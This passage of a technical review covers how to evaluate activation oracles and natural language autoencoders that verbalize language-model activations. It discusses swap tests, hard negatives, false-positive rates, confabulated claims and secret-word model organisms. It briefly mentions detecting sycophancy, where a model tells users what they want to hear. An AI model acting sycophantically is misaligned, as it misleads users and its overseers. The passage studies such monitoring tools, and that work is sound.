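Bersia and Gaintseva trained probes on the new oracles' internal states to find out whether the secret word was missing from those states or only from the oracles' answers. In the same-text condition, the probes identified the word 99–100% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, although the oracles almost never named it. Bersia and Gaintseva conclude that the oracles encode the word but fail to give it as an answer.

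This conclusion is probably right, but the probes alone don't establish it. The researchers averaged the oracle's internal states over the tokens of its written answer, so if an oracle always wrote "tree" for one model and "water" for another, a probe could tell the models apart from these wrong answers. The training and test examples also came from the same ten target models, so the probe could have identified each model by some feature unrelated to its word. Bersia and Gaintseva acknowledge this second problem for their probes on the target models. They found that those probes, when trained on one version of a model, also worked well on differently trained versions with the same word, but they describe no such check for the probes inside the oracles.

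Another experiment gives better evidence. The researchers switched off the effect of an oracle's training in selected layers and left the rest in place. Doing this in layers 18 to 23 made the oracle's own word 1.5 to 3 times as probable. For "wave", the probability rose from 0.126 to about 0.37. This change adds no information to the injected activations, so they must already have contained evidence for the word, and the intact oracle was not using that evidence. The experiment covered only the hint condition, with 20 examples per word, and some of the evidence may have come from the hints.

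The training procedure may be the cause. When all the training activations come from the "leaf" model, traces of "leaf" are probably present whatever the question is, so they never help the oracle choose an answer, and it may learn to discount them. No experiment has tested this explanation. If a tester used only the new oracles in a swap test on the same text, the answers would not change with the model, and the tester might wrongly conclude that the activations did not differ in any readable way, even though the standard oracle could usually read the word from them.

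### Hits and false positives

A high rate of correct answers can be misleading too, if the verbalizer often says the right word for the wrong model. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested this with NLAs and 20 secret words. They ran the same neutral prompt $x$ through a secret-word model and the original model, and gave the verbalizer the difference between the two activations at token position $p$:

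$$\Delta_p(x)=h_p(x;\theta_{\text{secret}})-h_p(x;\theta_{\text{original}})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for a model's weights. Subtracting one activation from the other cancels whatever the text contributes equally to both. The researchers then counted how often the descriptions for each secret-word model mentioned each of the 20 words. In the resulting table, the diagonal cells show hits and all others show false positives.

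Most secret words appeared much more often in descriptions of their own model than in descriptions of the others. The clearest exception was "book", which appeared in 40% of the descriptions of Qwen2.5-7B models with other secret words. "Song" was also common in descriptions of the wrong models, but less common than "book".

Suppose an investigator knows that a model has one of the 20 words, each equally likely, and sees "book" in its description. If the descriptions of the actual "book" model mention the word with probability $r$, the chance that this is the "book" model is

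$$\frac{\frac{1}{20}\,r}{\frac{1}{20}\,r+\frac{19}{20}\times 0.40}$$

Even with a perfect hit rate, $r=1$, the result is only about 12%. The table compares this best case with two invented ones.

| Word | Hit rate | False-positive rate | Swap gap | Chance that the model has this word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Book", best case | 100% | 40% | 60 points | 12% |
| "Book", invented hit rate | 60% | 40% | 20 points | 7% |
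| Another word, both rates invented | 30% | 2% | 28 points | 44% |

The word in the last row has the lowest hit rate but is by far the most informative when it appears. Its ratio of hits to false positives is 15, compared with at most 2.5 for "book", and this ratio is the relevant measure for interpreting a single description. The swap gap can also mislead here, because this word's gap is less than half that of the best case for "book".

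Blasi Núñez and colleagues sampled four descriptions of each activation difference and counted a mention if any of the four contained the word, which makes both rates higher than they would be with one description. If the four were independent and equally likely to contain "book", a rate of 40% would correspond to $1-0.6^{1/4}$, or about 12%, for a single description.

Repeated tests can also make a hit rate look more reliable than it is. The secret words appeared most often at positions before the user's prompt, where the activation is the same whatever the user asks, so testing twenty prompts there means describing the same vector repeatedly. Blasi Núñez and colleagues note that this explains why hit rates at these positions were often close to either 0% or 100%. Naming "moon" at one of these positions shows that the extra training left a readable trace of the word in the model, but not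 that the model was using the word to process a particular request.

The researchers then trained the verbalizer further, with a bonus for naming the right word. This could have simply taught it to mention more nouns, so they repeated the count on seven models kept out of training. For Qwen2.5-7B, the average hit rate rose from 9.2% to 35.8%, while false positives mostly stayed below 2%. Most of the improvement was therefore specific to the right model, although "snow" now appeared in up to 12.6% of the descriptions of some other models. The gain for Gemma-3-12B was much smaller, from 5.9% to 10.0%.

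With half the bonus, the verbalizer instead learned to mention secrets, hints or guessing in nearly all its descriptions, at almost every position. Every model in the test plays the guessing game, so these mentions are accurate for all of them, and a raw count would suggest near-perfect performance. A swap among these models would show no gap. To find out whether the verbalizer had detected the game at all, the tester would need a donor model with extra training on something else.

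In another run, the researchers built a kind of swap test into the reward by subtracting a penalty for each secret word named that belonged to a different training model. Hit rates rose faster at first but then fell back, and words about the game became more common. The researchers suggest that describing the game may have become a safe way to avoid naming a wrong word.

### Applying the judge to the wrong model

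When a language model grades the descriptions, it may also accept wrong ones. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They trained small models to have one of three habits: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in military contexts. For the oracle tests, they collected activations on unrelated prompts. A language model that was not told the habit tried to identify it from the oracle's answers, and a judge that was given the habit decided whether the guess was right.

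They then applied each judge to models with the other habits. If the judge for submarines accepts a guess about a model that prefers Italian food, that success is false. The rate of false successes gives a noise floor that matched scores have to exceed. The floor was very low for activation oracles. For the logit lens, which translates activations into likely words without a trained verbalizer, many of the matched scores were below the floor, so they were not evidence that the method had found the habit.

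A lenient judge therefore can't explain the oracles' average accuracy of 41% on the models that had learned their habits directly. However, this is an easy test for a judge because submarines are so different from cakes and Italian food. A model that prefers French food would be a harder negative. If the judge for Italian food accepted the guess "has a preference for European dishes", it would probably accept it for both models, which would raise the floor.

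The oracles were much less accurate, at 16%, on models that had learned the same habits by imitating another model's answers. Szablewski and colleagues matched the imitating models to the originals on how often they showed the habit, so weaker behaviour is unlikely to explain the drop. A low score on one model is therefore weak evidence about the oracle in general, because the target model's training can make the same habit much harder for the oracle to identify.

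### Positive controls and the wording of the question

A positive control helps explain why an answer doesn't follow a swap. The tester gives the oracle other activations that are known to contain the information. If the oracle also fails on these, its failure in the swap test isn't evidence about what the tested activations contain.

Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, ran such a control on a simple problem. A user wants to wash a car, the car wash is 100 metres away, and the user asks whether to walk or drive. The car has to be there, so the right answer is to drive, but Qwen3-8B recommended walking in 194 of 210 runs. Jo wanted to know whether an oracle could detect this recommendation before the model wrote it. For the positive control, the oracle received activations that started at the words in which the model recommended walking, from 16 runs. Only the question to the oracle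 varied:

| Question | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| "What answer is this model going to give?" | 2 of 16 |
| "What is the model recommending?" | 7 of 16 |
| "Is the model going to say walk or drive?" | 11 of 16 |

With the wording that gave 2 correct answers, a swap test would be almost useless. The oracle rarely named the recommendation even when the activations covered the recommendation itself, so its answers could seldom follow a donor. Jo concludes that every wording needs its own positive control. The sample is small, though, and even if the increase from 2 to 7 came from five gains and no losses, chance alone would produce a result this one-sided about 6% of the time. The increase from 2 to 11 is much harder to attribute to chance.

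The wording that worked best names both options, so an oracle may be biased toward one of them. All 16 runs recommended walking, so an oracle that always answered "walk" would have scored 16 out of 16. Jo checked for such a bias with activations from unrelated texts, such as recipes and arithmetic, and 19 of the oracle's 23 clear answers were "drive". At that rate it would have answered "walk" only about three times in 16, so its 11 correct answers are good evidence that it was reading the activations. The same bias makes a "drive" answer weak evidence about what the activations contain.

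The oracle passed the positive control, which made the main test possible. Just before the model stated its recommendation, the oracle's answer was "walk" in 10 of the 16 runs that ended in a recommendation to walk and in 5 of the 6 that ended in a recommendation to drive. The oracle's answers were therefore no better at indicating what the model was about to recommend, although six runs are too few for a firm conclusion.

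Jo suggests that the model leans towards walking by default and that longer reasoning sometimes overrides this late in the process. The words at the tested positions don't explain the answers. In eight cases they included "drive" or "driving" but not "walk", and the oracle still said "walk" in five. But the oracle is a retrained copy of Qwen3-8B, so if it recovered the user's question from the activations and answered it, it would probably say "walk" too, whatever the target model was about to recommend. The unrelated texts can't rule this out because they don't contain the question. To separate the two explanations, a tester would need more runs that share a question but end in different recommendations.

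### Vague answers and answers that default to "No"

Vague answers fail a swap test even when they are true, and they are also a problem in practice. Bauer and colleagues report that Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda found vagueness and invented details to be major obstacles when they tried to use activation oracles in 2026. The new training recipe raised a chance-adjusted specificity score from 0.076 to 0.205, which reduced vagueness but did not remove it. More specific answers also gave the oracle more opportunities to invent details. Injecting the activations more strongly helped, raising the score for avoiding invented details from 79% to 85%.

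Yes-or-no questions remove most of the vagueness but introduce a calibration problem. Jakkli and colleagues had found that oracles performed near chance at detecting sycophancy, where a model tells users what they want to hear. Bauer and colleagues found that oracles built on Qwen models often answer "No" whatever the question. On one sycophancy task, the original oracle was right 50% of the time. But when Bauer and colleagues ranked the cases by the gap between the oracle's scores for "Yes" and "No", a randomly chosen sycophantic case ranked above a randomly chosen ordinary one 83% of the time (an AUC of 0.83). The scores therefore contained a good deal of information about sycophancy, but it rarely changed the oracle's answer.

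A swap test that compares only the written answers can miss a change in the oracle's probabilities. If a swap raises the probability of "Yes" from 5% to 40%, the oracle answers "No" both times. Recording the probabilities would show a clear effect. As a control, the tester still needs donors whose correct answer is the same as the original's.

For open questions, Bauer and colleagues recommend sampling several answers and keeping only those on which most samples agree. In a secret-word task, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. Requiring at least eight of ten samples to agree kept 19.4% of the cases, and 94.3% of those were right, so the filter yielded a correct answer in only about 18% of all cases.

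Agreement between samples doesn't rule out a consistent error. A verbalizer that mentions "book" for many different models may do so in sample after sample. The retrained oracles of Bersia and Gaintseva were often confident when they were wrong. In one same-text example, the oracle trained on the "moon" model gave its first choice a probability of 0.85 and "moon" almost zero. On strict models, these oracles were more certain than the standard oracle in every condition, although no better at naming the word. Swapping in activations from a model with a different secret word would reveal an answer that stays the same regardless of the model, even if every sample agrees on it.

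## Natural language autoencoders tested against related texts and single false claims

An activation oracle usually gives a short answer, so a tester can easily see whether the answer followed the swap. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) writes a paragraph of many claims, which can pass a swap with a random donor if just one claim identifies the topic correctly, even if the rest are false. Testing the other claims requires alternatives closer to the original explanation. Researchers have tried explanations of similar texts and copies of the NLA's own explanation with a single claim changed. NLAs did well against the explanations of similar texts, but the result was close to chance in the one study that changed single claims.

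### Explanations of similar texts

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, compared each explanation with a hard negative, which in their study is the explanation of a closely related text that has a different answer to some question. They illustrate this with the sentences "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". The sentences share every word but give opposite answers to "Who lent the book?" A judge model sees the question, the two possible answers and one explanation, but not the text. The hard-negative separation is

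$$S=\ln\frac{p(y\mid z_{\text{matched}})}{p(y\mid z_{\text{hard}})}$$

where $y$ is the right answer for the original text and $p$ is the probability that the judge gives it. Suppose the judge gives "Alice" a probability of 0.9 after reading the explanation of the first sentence, and 0.2 after reading the explanation of the second. The separation is then $\ln 4.5$, or 1.5 nats. If both explanations say only that someone lent a book, both probabilities are 0.5 and the separation is zero.

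Lek and colleagues used Anthropic's recipe to train new NLAs for three open models, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B and Apertus-v1.5-8B. After the initial training on summaries, the average separation was roughly 0.6 to 1.1 nats, depending on the model. It rose to between 1.2 and 2.4 nats within the first few hundred steps of reinforcement learning, as the explanations came to contain more of the information that distinguishes a text from its neighbour.

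The researchers also split the separation into two parts, using the judge's probability without any explanation as the baseline. The matched gain is the improvement from no explanation to the right one, and the mismatch penalty is the drop from no explanation to the neighbour's. Most of the rise in separation came from the penalty, which grew from 0.44–0.83 to 0.91–1.86 nats, while the gain grew from 0.19–0.29 to 0.31–0.49 nats.

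The two parts are less independent than they look. Each pair has only two possible answers, and each text takes a turn as the original. If the explanation of the second sentence gives "Bob" a probability of 0.8, it must give "Alice" 0.2, so the penalty for one text depends on how well the other text's explanation works. Averaged over both texts, the separation is exactly the average log-odds of the right answer given the matched explanation:

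$$\bar S=\text{average of }\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A two-choice question about the matched explanations would therefore measure everything the swap measures. The test is demanding because it uses a question whose answer differs between similar texts.

Log-odds can also make performance look more uniform than it is. If the judge gives every right answer a probability of 0.91, the average separation is 2.3 nats. It is also 2.3 nats if half the explanations raise the probability to 0.99 and the other half leave it at 0.5, although the judge would then be right only about 75% of the time. The matched gain distinguishes these cases because it can't exceed $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, per question. It would be 0.60 nats in the uniform case and 0.34 in the uneven one. The measured gains are lower than a uniform probability would produce, so some explanations must clearly identify the right answer while others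 leave the judge guessing or mislead it.

Many pairs were probably less alike than the sentences about Alice and Bob. Lek and colleagues chose partners by similarity of wording within each of 12 datasets. Each dataset had 112 texts, and almost every text was in exactly one pair. With so few texts to choose from, many must have had a partner that differed in several ways, and the judge could then find the answer without fine detail.

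### Explanations that are informative and mostly false

A separate judge checked the explanations against the text. It split each explanation into individual claims and marked each one as supported, contradicted or unsupported. It skipped predictions about later text and claims about the model's hidden computation, which the text can't confirm. Lek and colleagues applied this check to their own NLAs and to four that Anthropic had released:

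| Target model of the released NLA | Right answers about the text | Claims contradicted or unsupported | Share of the explanation taken up by such claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4% | 92.6% | 74.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.7% | 83.1% | 67.5% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85.7% | 76.3% | 55.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7% | 76.4% | 56.9% |

The first column of figures comes from a judge that saw only the explanation and answered questions about topic, sentiment, tense and similar properties. Its answers were mostly right even though most of the claims it read were unsupported. For example, one text said that Jonn Hart is the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation gave his real name as Kristopher Ellis, then gave two other versions, all wrong. A reader would still learn that the text reveals someone's real name, which is enough to distinguish it from most other texts.

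The rejection rates probably overstate how often an NLA is wrong about longer documents. If many of the texts are as short as the one about Jonn Hart, they contain too few facts to fill an explanation of several snippets. "Unsupported" also covers details that the text doesn't mention, and an automated judge applies the label. But even allowing generously for these problems, any single detail in these explanations is too unreliable to trust on its own.

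As reconstruction improved during training, the explanations got worse in other ways. Lek and colleagues combined the share of rejected claims and the number of writing defects into one index, with equal weight on each measure's growth relative to its starting value. Over training, the index correlated with FVE at 0.78 for Qwen, 0.96 for Gemma and 0.90 for Apertus. Any two quantities that both rise during training will correlate strongly, so these figures don't show that better reconstruction causes confabulation.

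The index also reflects the writing more than the false claims. The share of rejected claims was already high and rose by at most 11 percentage points. Writing defects rose by 0.71 to 1.00 per explanation, to around 1.5, so they roughly doubled or more.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found a substantial rate of false claims in their Claude NLAs, but the rate stayed roughly flat during training. The two studies used different target models and judges, which may explain why only one found a rise.

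Anthropic's researchers also looked at which claims tend to be false. They ran the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary text and used Claude Haiku 4.5 to extract and check the claims in its explanations. Claims about a text's theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations. Most of the false claims were related to the text. For example, the NLA's explanation for a passage about Korean historical records included the claim that the passage cited the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a source the passage did not mention. Claims that recurred in the explanations of several neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true. The researchers therefore read NLA explanations for recurring themes and put little weight on isolated details.

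The researchers then deleted claims one at a time and measured how much the reconstruction error rose. Deleting a true claim raised the error more than deleting a false one, and deleting a related false claim raised it more than deleting an unrelated false claim. Both patterns were noisy, and they call the reconstructor only a weak check on individual claims.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that these results show sensitivity to proximity. In their view, a claim helps if its wording leads the reconstructor to the right region of activation space, and true claims help most only because they are usually the closest. If the score measured truth, they say, all false claims would score equally badly. This doesn't follow, because a false claim can contain true information. The claim about the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok* is false, but it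 also conveys that the text concerns Korean history. Deleting it removes that true information, so even a score that responded only to truth would make related false claims look useful. The deletion experiment therefore can't distinguish between the two explanations. Under either one, training can reward a false detail because it conveys the correct theme.

### Two ways to reduce the false claims

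Lek and colleagues propose a different training reward, which they call Flow-NLA. They begin with a gap in the usual one. The standard reconstructor has to commit to a single vector. If activations and estimates both have length 1, the lowest average loss it can reach for an explanation $z$ is

$$2-2\,\|\mu(z)\|$$

where $\mu(z)$ is the average of all the activations that $z$ could describe. An explanation that narrows down the possibilities without changing their average therefore earns nothing.

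Suppose an activation points right, left, up or down with equal probability. The explanation "horizontal" rules out up and down, but the best possible loss is still 2, because right and left average to zero, just as all four directions do.

In Flow-NLA, the reconstructor receives the explanation and a noisy copy of the activation, and must predict the noise. If the noisy copy lies about halfway between right and up, the word "horizontal" indicates that the original points right, which lowers the error. The reward adds up the errors over a wide range of noise levels, from almost pure noise to almost none. The word "horizontal" adds about 0.69 nats, or $\ln 2$, to the reward because it halves the number of possibilities.

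The next table compares Flow-NLA with the standard method on the same target models.

| Target model | Reward | Right answers about the text | Claims rejected | Writing defects per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Standard | 79.7% | 83.7% | 1.63 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Flow-NLA | 80.3% | 71.9% | 0.99 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Standard | 84.2% | 77.8% | 1.38 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Flow-NLA | 83.8% | 60.8% | 0.89 |
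| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Standard | 77.5% | 81.3% | 1.50 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Flow-NLA | 78.4% | 72.8% | 0.75 |

The share of rejected claims is 8.5 to 17 percentage points lower with Flow-NLA, and the answers about the text are about as good. Flow-NLA did better at predicting whether the target model would answer a request, refuse it or ask for clarification when that model was Gemma, but worse when it was Qwen or Apertus.

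The theory doesn't explain this pattern well. It predicts that explanations will carry more information, but with Flow-NLA the hard-negative separation was about the same for Apertus and slightly lower for Qwen and Gemma. The improvement was in truthfulness and style, which the new reward doesn't measure either. One possible cause has little to do with the argument about averages. Flow-NLA scores explanations with a slowly updated average of past reconstructors, while the standard recipe uses the latest one, and a steadier reward may make the writing drift less. Lek and colleagues caution that the comparison doesn't show that the new objective caused the whole difference. Even the best of the three NLAs had 61% of its claims rejected.

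A more direct approach is to penalise false claims. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained NLAs for Qwen3-8B and added a reward from a judge model that checked each explanation against the text and several sampled continuations. Using this reward throughout training reduced the number of false claims, but apparently by making the explanations vague. For example, one text announced a Korean language event with Cornell gift cards as a prize. The ordinary NLA's explanation placed the event at Berkeley and at Loyola in Chicago, while the explanation from the NLA trained with the extra reward described an "academic event or presentation announcement" in a "likely university setting".

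The second description is true, so a grader who checked it against the text would accept it. But neither explanation would distinguish the Cornell event from a similar one at another university. The judge was instructed to give vague statements almost no credit, and the explanations became vague anyway. Claim accuracy alone is therefore a poor measure, for the same reason that a matched score is.

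Bazzani and Mossing got a better result by training for 500 steps without the judge and then 50 with it. The accuracy of checkable claims improved substantially, while a vagueness rating rose only from 3.2 to 3.6. The NLAs became less sensitive to concepts injected into the target model, but other scores did not clearly fall. Claude Opus 4.8 both supplied the reward and measured the final accuracy, so part of the improvement may be specific to that judge. A test against similar texts would show whether the surviving claims are still detailed enough to tell those texts apart.

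### A single changed claim

The closest alternative to an explanation is the same explanation with one claim altered. Denamganaï tested such alternatives on a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, using conversations from WildChat, a collection of real exchanges with a chatbot. For each conversation, he took one activation near the end and a lineup of nine texts, one of which was the NLA's own explanation. The reconstructor turned each text into a vector, and the text's score was the cosine between that vector and the real activation. This reverses the earlier lineups, which compared one explanation with several activations.

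With $c_0$ as the account taken to be true and $c_1$ to $c_K$ as the others, the lineup score is

$$\mathbb{E}_h\left[\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbf{1}\big[s(c_0,h)>s(c_k,h)\big]\right],\qquad s(c,h)=\cos\big(AR(c),h\big)$$

The bracket $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the true account scores higher and 0 otherwise, so the lineup score is the average share of rivals that the true account outscores. If it outscores six of eight rivals in one conversation and four of eight in another, the lineup score is 0.625, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

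In the easy version, the eight rivals were explanations of other conversations. The true explanation won all 320 comparisons, eight in each of 40 conversations. When the reconstructor had to match an explanation to one of 40 activations, it succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 2.5% for guessing. Denamganaï calls this ability identification, and it doesn't require a good description. He cites earlier work by Sviatoslav Chalnev, whose similar system picked the right activation out of 1,000 in 95.7% of cases, although simple linear probes were better at classifying the same activations.

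For the hard version, Denamganaï had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct change one, two or four claims in each explanation while keeping the grammar, tone and length the same. In one rival, the user's concern changed from trademark compliance to copyright compliance, and the other eight claims stayed the same. Between 96% and 98% of the words in the rivals came from the original. He counted a changed claim as false if its new content did not appear in the conversation.

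The rewriting often left the meaning unchanged, for example by replacing "benefits" with "advantages", so a second model judged whether each rival said something different. Denamganaï first tested this judge on known cases. It recognised identical pairs 97.5% of the time and heavily altered pairs every time. It accepted only 48% of the rivals with one changed claim as different, and he used only accepted rivals in his main results.

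| Text competing with the original explanation | How often the original scored higher | Average increase in the reconstruction's error |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation of another conversation | 100% | 23.86° |
| Rival with one false claim | 60.2% | 0.06° |
| Original with one word replaced mechanically | 48–51% | 0.05° |
| Light paraphrase with every claim kept | Not tested | 1.78° |

The true account beat the rivals with one false claim in 60.2% of comparisons, with a standard error of 6.7 points over 35 conversations. That is about 1.5 standard errors above chance. The 95% interval runs from 47.1% to 72.8%, so the reconstructor may have no ability to detect the false claim, or a moderate one. If the true rate is about 60%, it would take roughly 63 conversations to reduce the standard error to 5 points, which would put the result two standard errors above chance. The current result is firm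 evidence only that the reconstructor is much worse at this task than at telling conversations apart.

Denamganaï thinks the small advantage is real, because mechanical word replacements showed none. He had predicted that fluent false rivals would be harder to reject than clumsy mechanical ones. Instead, the original beat the fluent rivals 10 to 15 points more often than comparable mechanical ones, but the $p$-values were 0.048, 0.096 and 0.075. With three tests and only one result just under the usual threshold, this is weak support for his view.

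The rivals contain a few words by another model, so unfamiliar wording might have made their reconstructions worse. To check, Denamganaï had the same model paraphrase 60 explanations without changing their claims. The median paraphrase moved the reconstruction only 2.1% as far as switching to another conversation's explanation did, so a private code shared by the verbalizer and reconstructor probably doesn't explain much of the rival result. But 5% of the paraphrases moved it more than a quarter of that distance, which probably explains why the average in the table is as high as 1.78°. By that average, a true account in different words affects the reconstruction about 30 times as much as a false account in nearly the same words.

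### How little a false claim costs in training

The training reward depends only on how close the reconstruction is to the activation being explained. Training doesn't check whether a different explanation would have done equally well, and a claim within an explanation affects the reward only by changing how close the reconstruction is.

Denamganaï's measurements show how small this effect can be. The reconstruction from an original explanation missed the activation by about 22°. Changing one word moved the reconstruction by about 1.6°, but almost at right angles to the existing error. For an exact right angle, the new error $\theta$ follows from

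$$\cos\theta=\cos 22^\circ\times\cos 1.6^\circ$$

which gives about 22.06°, an increase of only 0.06°.

The squared distance between two vectors of length 1 is $2-2\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between them. An error of 22° gives a loss of 0.146, and an extra 0.06° raises the loss by less than 0.001, or about half a percent. Using another conversation's explanation raises it to about 0.61. Training therefore strongly favours explanations that match the conversation, but it barely rewards the verbalizer for writing "trademark" instead of "copyright". Explanations of the same activation also vary from sample to sample, which could easily hide such a small difference.

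Šekrst and Geld describe a related problem with claims about what a state does. They imagine an explanation that makes two claims, that the state responds to words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. If the list of words is enough to rebuild the activation, the stated purpose doesn't improve the reconstruction. Replacing it with a false purpose would then reduce accuracy only as much as the new wording happens to shift the reconstructed vector. This is a thought experiment, and they assume that the purpose adds nothing. With a real activation it might add something, since a model softening bad news may be in a measurably different state from one merely processing the word "sorry".

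Despite these arguments, an NLA may still distinguish some true claims from close alternatives. Sometimes the detail that makes a claim true also makes a large difference to the activation, and the ordinary reward then favours the true claim. The rise in hard-negative separation during training suggests that this happens fairly often for differences between whole texts, but the objective doesn't guarantee it for any particular detail.

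Denamganaï proposes adding a term that compares the true account with false ones, such as

$$\max\Big(0,\;\gamma-s(c_0,h)+\max_k s(c_k,h)\Big)$$

The penalty disappears only when the true account beats its best rival by a margin $\gamma$. Nobody has yet trained an NLA this way. This training would need reliable labels for true and false accounts, which researchers can get for claims about the text but not for most claims about the model. Unreliable judgements also limited the swap-based reward that Bauer and colleagues tried for activation oracles.

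### Whether the original claims were true

The 60.2% depends on Denamganaï's assumption that the NLA's own explanation is true, which other results in this area make doubtful. The judge used by Lek and colleagues rejected 92.6% of the checkable claims from a released NLA for the same target model. If the NLA had wrongly written "trademark" and the rewriter changed it to "copyright", both accounts would be false, and there would be no reason to expect a better reconstruction from either.

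A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Let $q$ be the share of altered claims that were true before the change, and let $t$ be how often the reconstructor prefers a true claim to a false one. If it has no preference between two false claims, the expected score is

$$0.5+q\,(t-0.5)$$

If every altered claim was originally true, a score of 0.60 means $t$ is also 0.60. But if only one in five was true, a reconstructor that never made a mistake would get the same score. The actual share of true claims is unknown, but it may be well above the 7% that the rejection rate would suggest, because the conversations are different and the rewriter may have picked broad claims, which tend to be more accurate.

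This problem is easy to fix for claims about the conversation. A tester can keep only the rivals whose original claim the conversation supports, then recalculate the score. Until someone does this, we can't know whether the score is low because the reconstructor is bad at distinguishing true claims from false ones or because few of the verbalizer's original claims were true.

### A reconstructor in place of a human reader

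Denamganaï wants to know whether a person could use an explanation to tell a true account from a false one. He tests the reconstructor in place of a person and regards its score as an upper bound on what a person could achieve, because the reconstructor was trained with the verbalizer and its output is compared directly with the activation.

That bound can't hold for these lineups, because the true account in each one is the explanation itself. A person who had read the explanation would recognise it and score 100% without learning anything about the activation. Denamganaï acknowledges that the message and the right answer coincide, and suggests using paraphrases as the true accounts. Even then, a person who had read "trademark" would easily reject "copyright". The person's main difficulty is that the explanation might be wrong.

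The experiment is better understood as a test of whether comparing a text with the activation can expose a false claim. A person can't make that comparison unaided, and the reconstructor is the obvious tool for it. Similarly, in the deletion experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the reconstructor separated true from false claims only on average and with a lot of noise.

A small probe trained on the reconstructor's output might do better than the cosine. In one trial, Denamganaï's probe separated original explanations from reworded ones 90.3% of the time, compared with 53.3% for the cosine. But the reworded versions kept their meaning, so the probe may have learned to detect editing. He has not yet tested it on rival explanations that contain false claims.

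The study is also small, covering one NLA for one target model, one layer and one position in each conversation, and it is a draft by a single author. Many lineups were incomplete, with 119 of the 320 places for one-claim rivals left empty. The rivals are all edits of finished explanations, but users are concerned about false claims that a verbalizer writes itself, which may be easier or harder to detect.

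### Claims that the conversation settles

All the false claims in these experiments are about the text. Denamganaï separates such claims from those that only the model's internal state can settle. By his definition, evidence settles a claim as true if the claim holds in every run of the model that could have produced that evidence. So a conversation doesn't settle the claim that the model plans to refuse the next request if one version of the model would refuse after exactly the same words and another would not.

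If monitors make full use of their inputs, giving them the activation as well as the conversation can improve their accuracy only on claims that the conversation doesn't settle. In the experiments with activation oracles, claims about the secret words were of this kind when every model processed the same neutral text.

An explanation can help a reader even when the information is already in the text, because real readers don't make full use of a text. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to identify the native language or age group of the writer of an essay or blog post, or the period when a book excerpt was written. For almost every wording of the question, Qwen did better from NLA explanations of its own activations than from the text. But Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen when both had only the text, so much of the information was in the text and the explanations helped a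 weaker reader use it. A text-only baseline for an NLA should therefore use the strongest available reader.

Bazzani and Mossing also built a test that comes closer to testing a claim about the model. They gave Qwen3-8B 30 multiple-choice questions with the right option marked, followed by one with a wrong option marked. They kept the cases in which the model answered the last question wrongly, then removed that question's mark to see whether the model still made the mistake. A judge read the NLA's explanation and estimated whether the mark had caused the error. Every conversation in the test contained a misleading mark and a wrong answer, so an accurate description of the mark was not enough to show whether it had caused the error. Performance improved in the first 100 training steps, then stayed flat despite more training and changes to the NLA's design.

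One possible reason is that a single activation contains little information about what the model would have done without the mark. Testing whether an explainer can read a state at all is easier when the researcher already knows what the state contains. Denamganaï suggests creating such cases by keeping the conversation the same and adding different vectors to the model's activations, where each vector pushes the model towards a known trait. Someone who read only the conversation would have to guess which vector the researcher had added. The researcher would need to confirm from the model's behaviour that each vector had the intended effect, and check that the altered activations still resembled those the NLA was trained on.

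## False explanations that still carry information

An NLA could describe every legal text as "red" and every recipe as "blue". Both descriptions are false, but they identify the kind of text perfectly. A reconstructor that has learned the code turns "red" into a typical legal activation and "blue" into a typical recipe activation. Swapping the two explanations makes both reconstructions much worse, so the NLA passes the swap test with a large gap.

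If legal texts and recipes are equally common, "red" and "blue" carry one bit of information about the activation, exactly as much as "legal text" and "recipe" would. The same is true of any consistent renaming. Let $\pi$ be a rule that replaces each explanation with a different one and never gives two explanations the same replacement. If the verbalizer writes $\pi(z)$ instead of $z$, and the reconstructor undoes the renaming before it reads, then

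$$AR_\pi(\pi(z)) = AR(z)$$

The reconstructions, the training loss and the swap gap all stay the same, so the reconstruction objective scores the true and false versions equally.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their objective doesn't require an explanation to be readable or related to the activation's content. Šekrst and Geld point out that the penalty on unusual writing compares the verbalizer's word probabilities with those it had just after learning to imitate the summaries. The penalty would discourage a sudden change to "red" and "blue", but it doesn't check any claim against the text.

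A false explanation can also carry information without a private code, as the invented reference to the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok* did. A wrong detail on the right theme is useful to almost any reader, because they don't have to learn a code first.

### Reversing one claim at a time

Dingeto tested which claims in an explanation the reconstruction depends on. A language model changes one claim $c$ in an explanation $z$ to a specific alternative, such as another name or date, and leaves the rest alone. The fall in the floor-normalised score is

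$$\Delta\tilde r(c)=\tilde r(z)-\tilde r(z_{\neg c})$$

where $z_{\neg c}$ is the edited explanation. A claim is grounded if the fall is larger than a threshold $\tau$. In this sense, "grounded" means only that the reconstructor uses the claim. The word "red" in the toy code is grounded, although it is false.

Dingeto ran this audit on 1,517 specific claims from a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, using explanations of ordinary web text. The NLA had a normalised score of 0.84, but only 2.1% of the claims were grounded at a threshold of 0.05, compared with 4.2% at 0.02 and 1.6% at 0.10. Changing a single claim nearly always made little difference to the reconstruction.

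Larger changes to the explanation had very different effects:

| Change to the whole explanation | Normalised score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Paraphrase | 0.75 |
| Function words masked | 0.72 |
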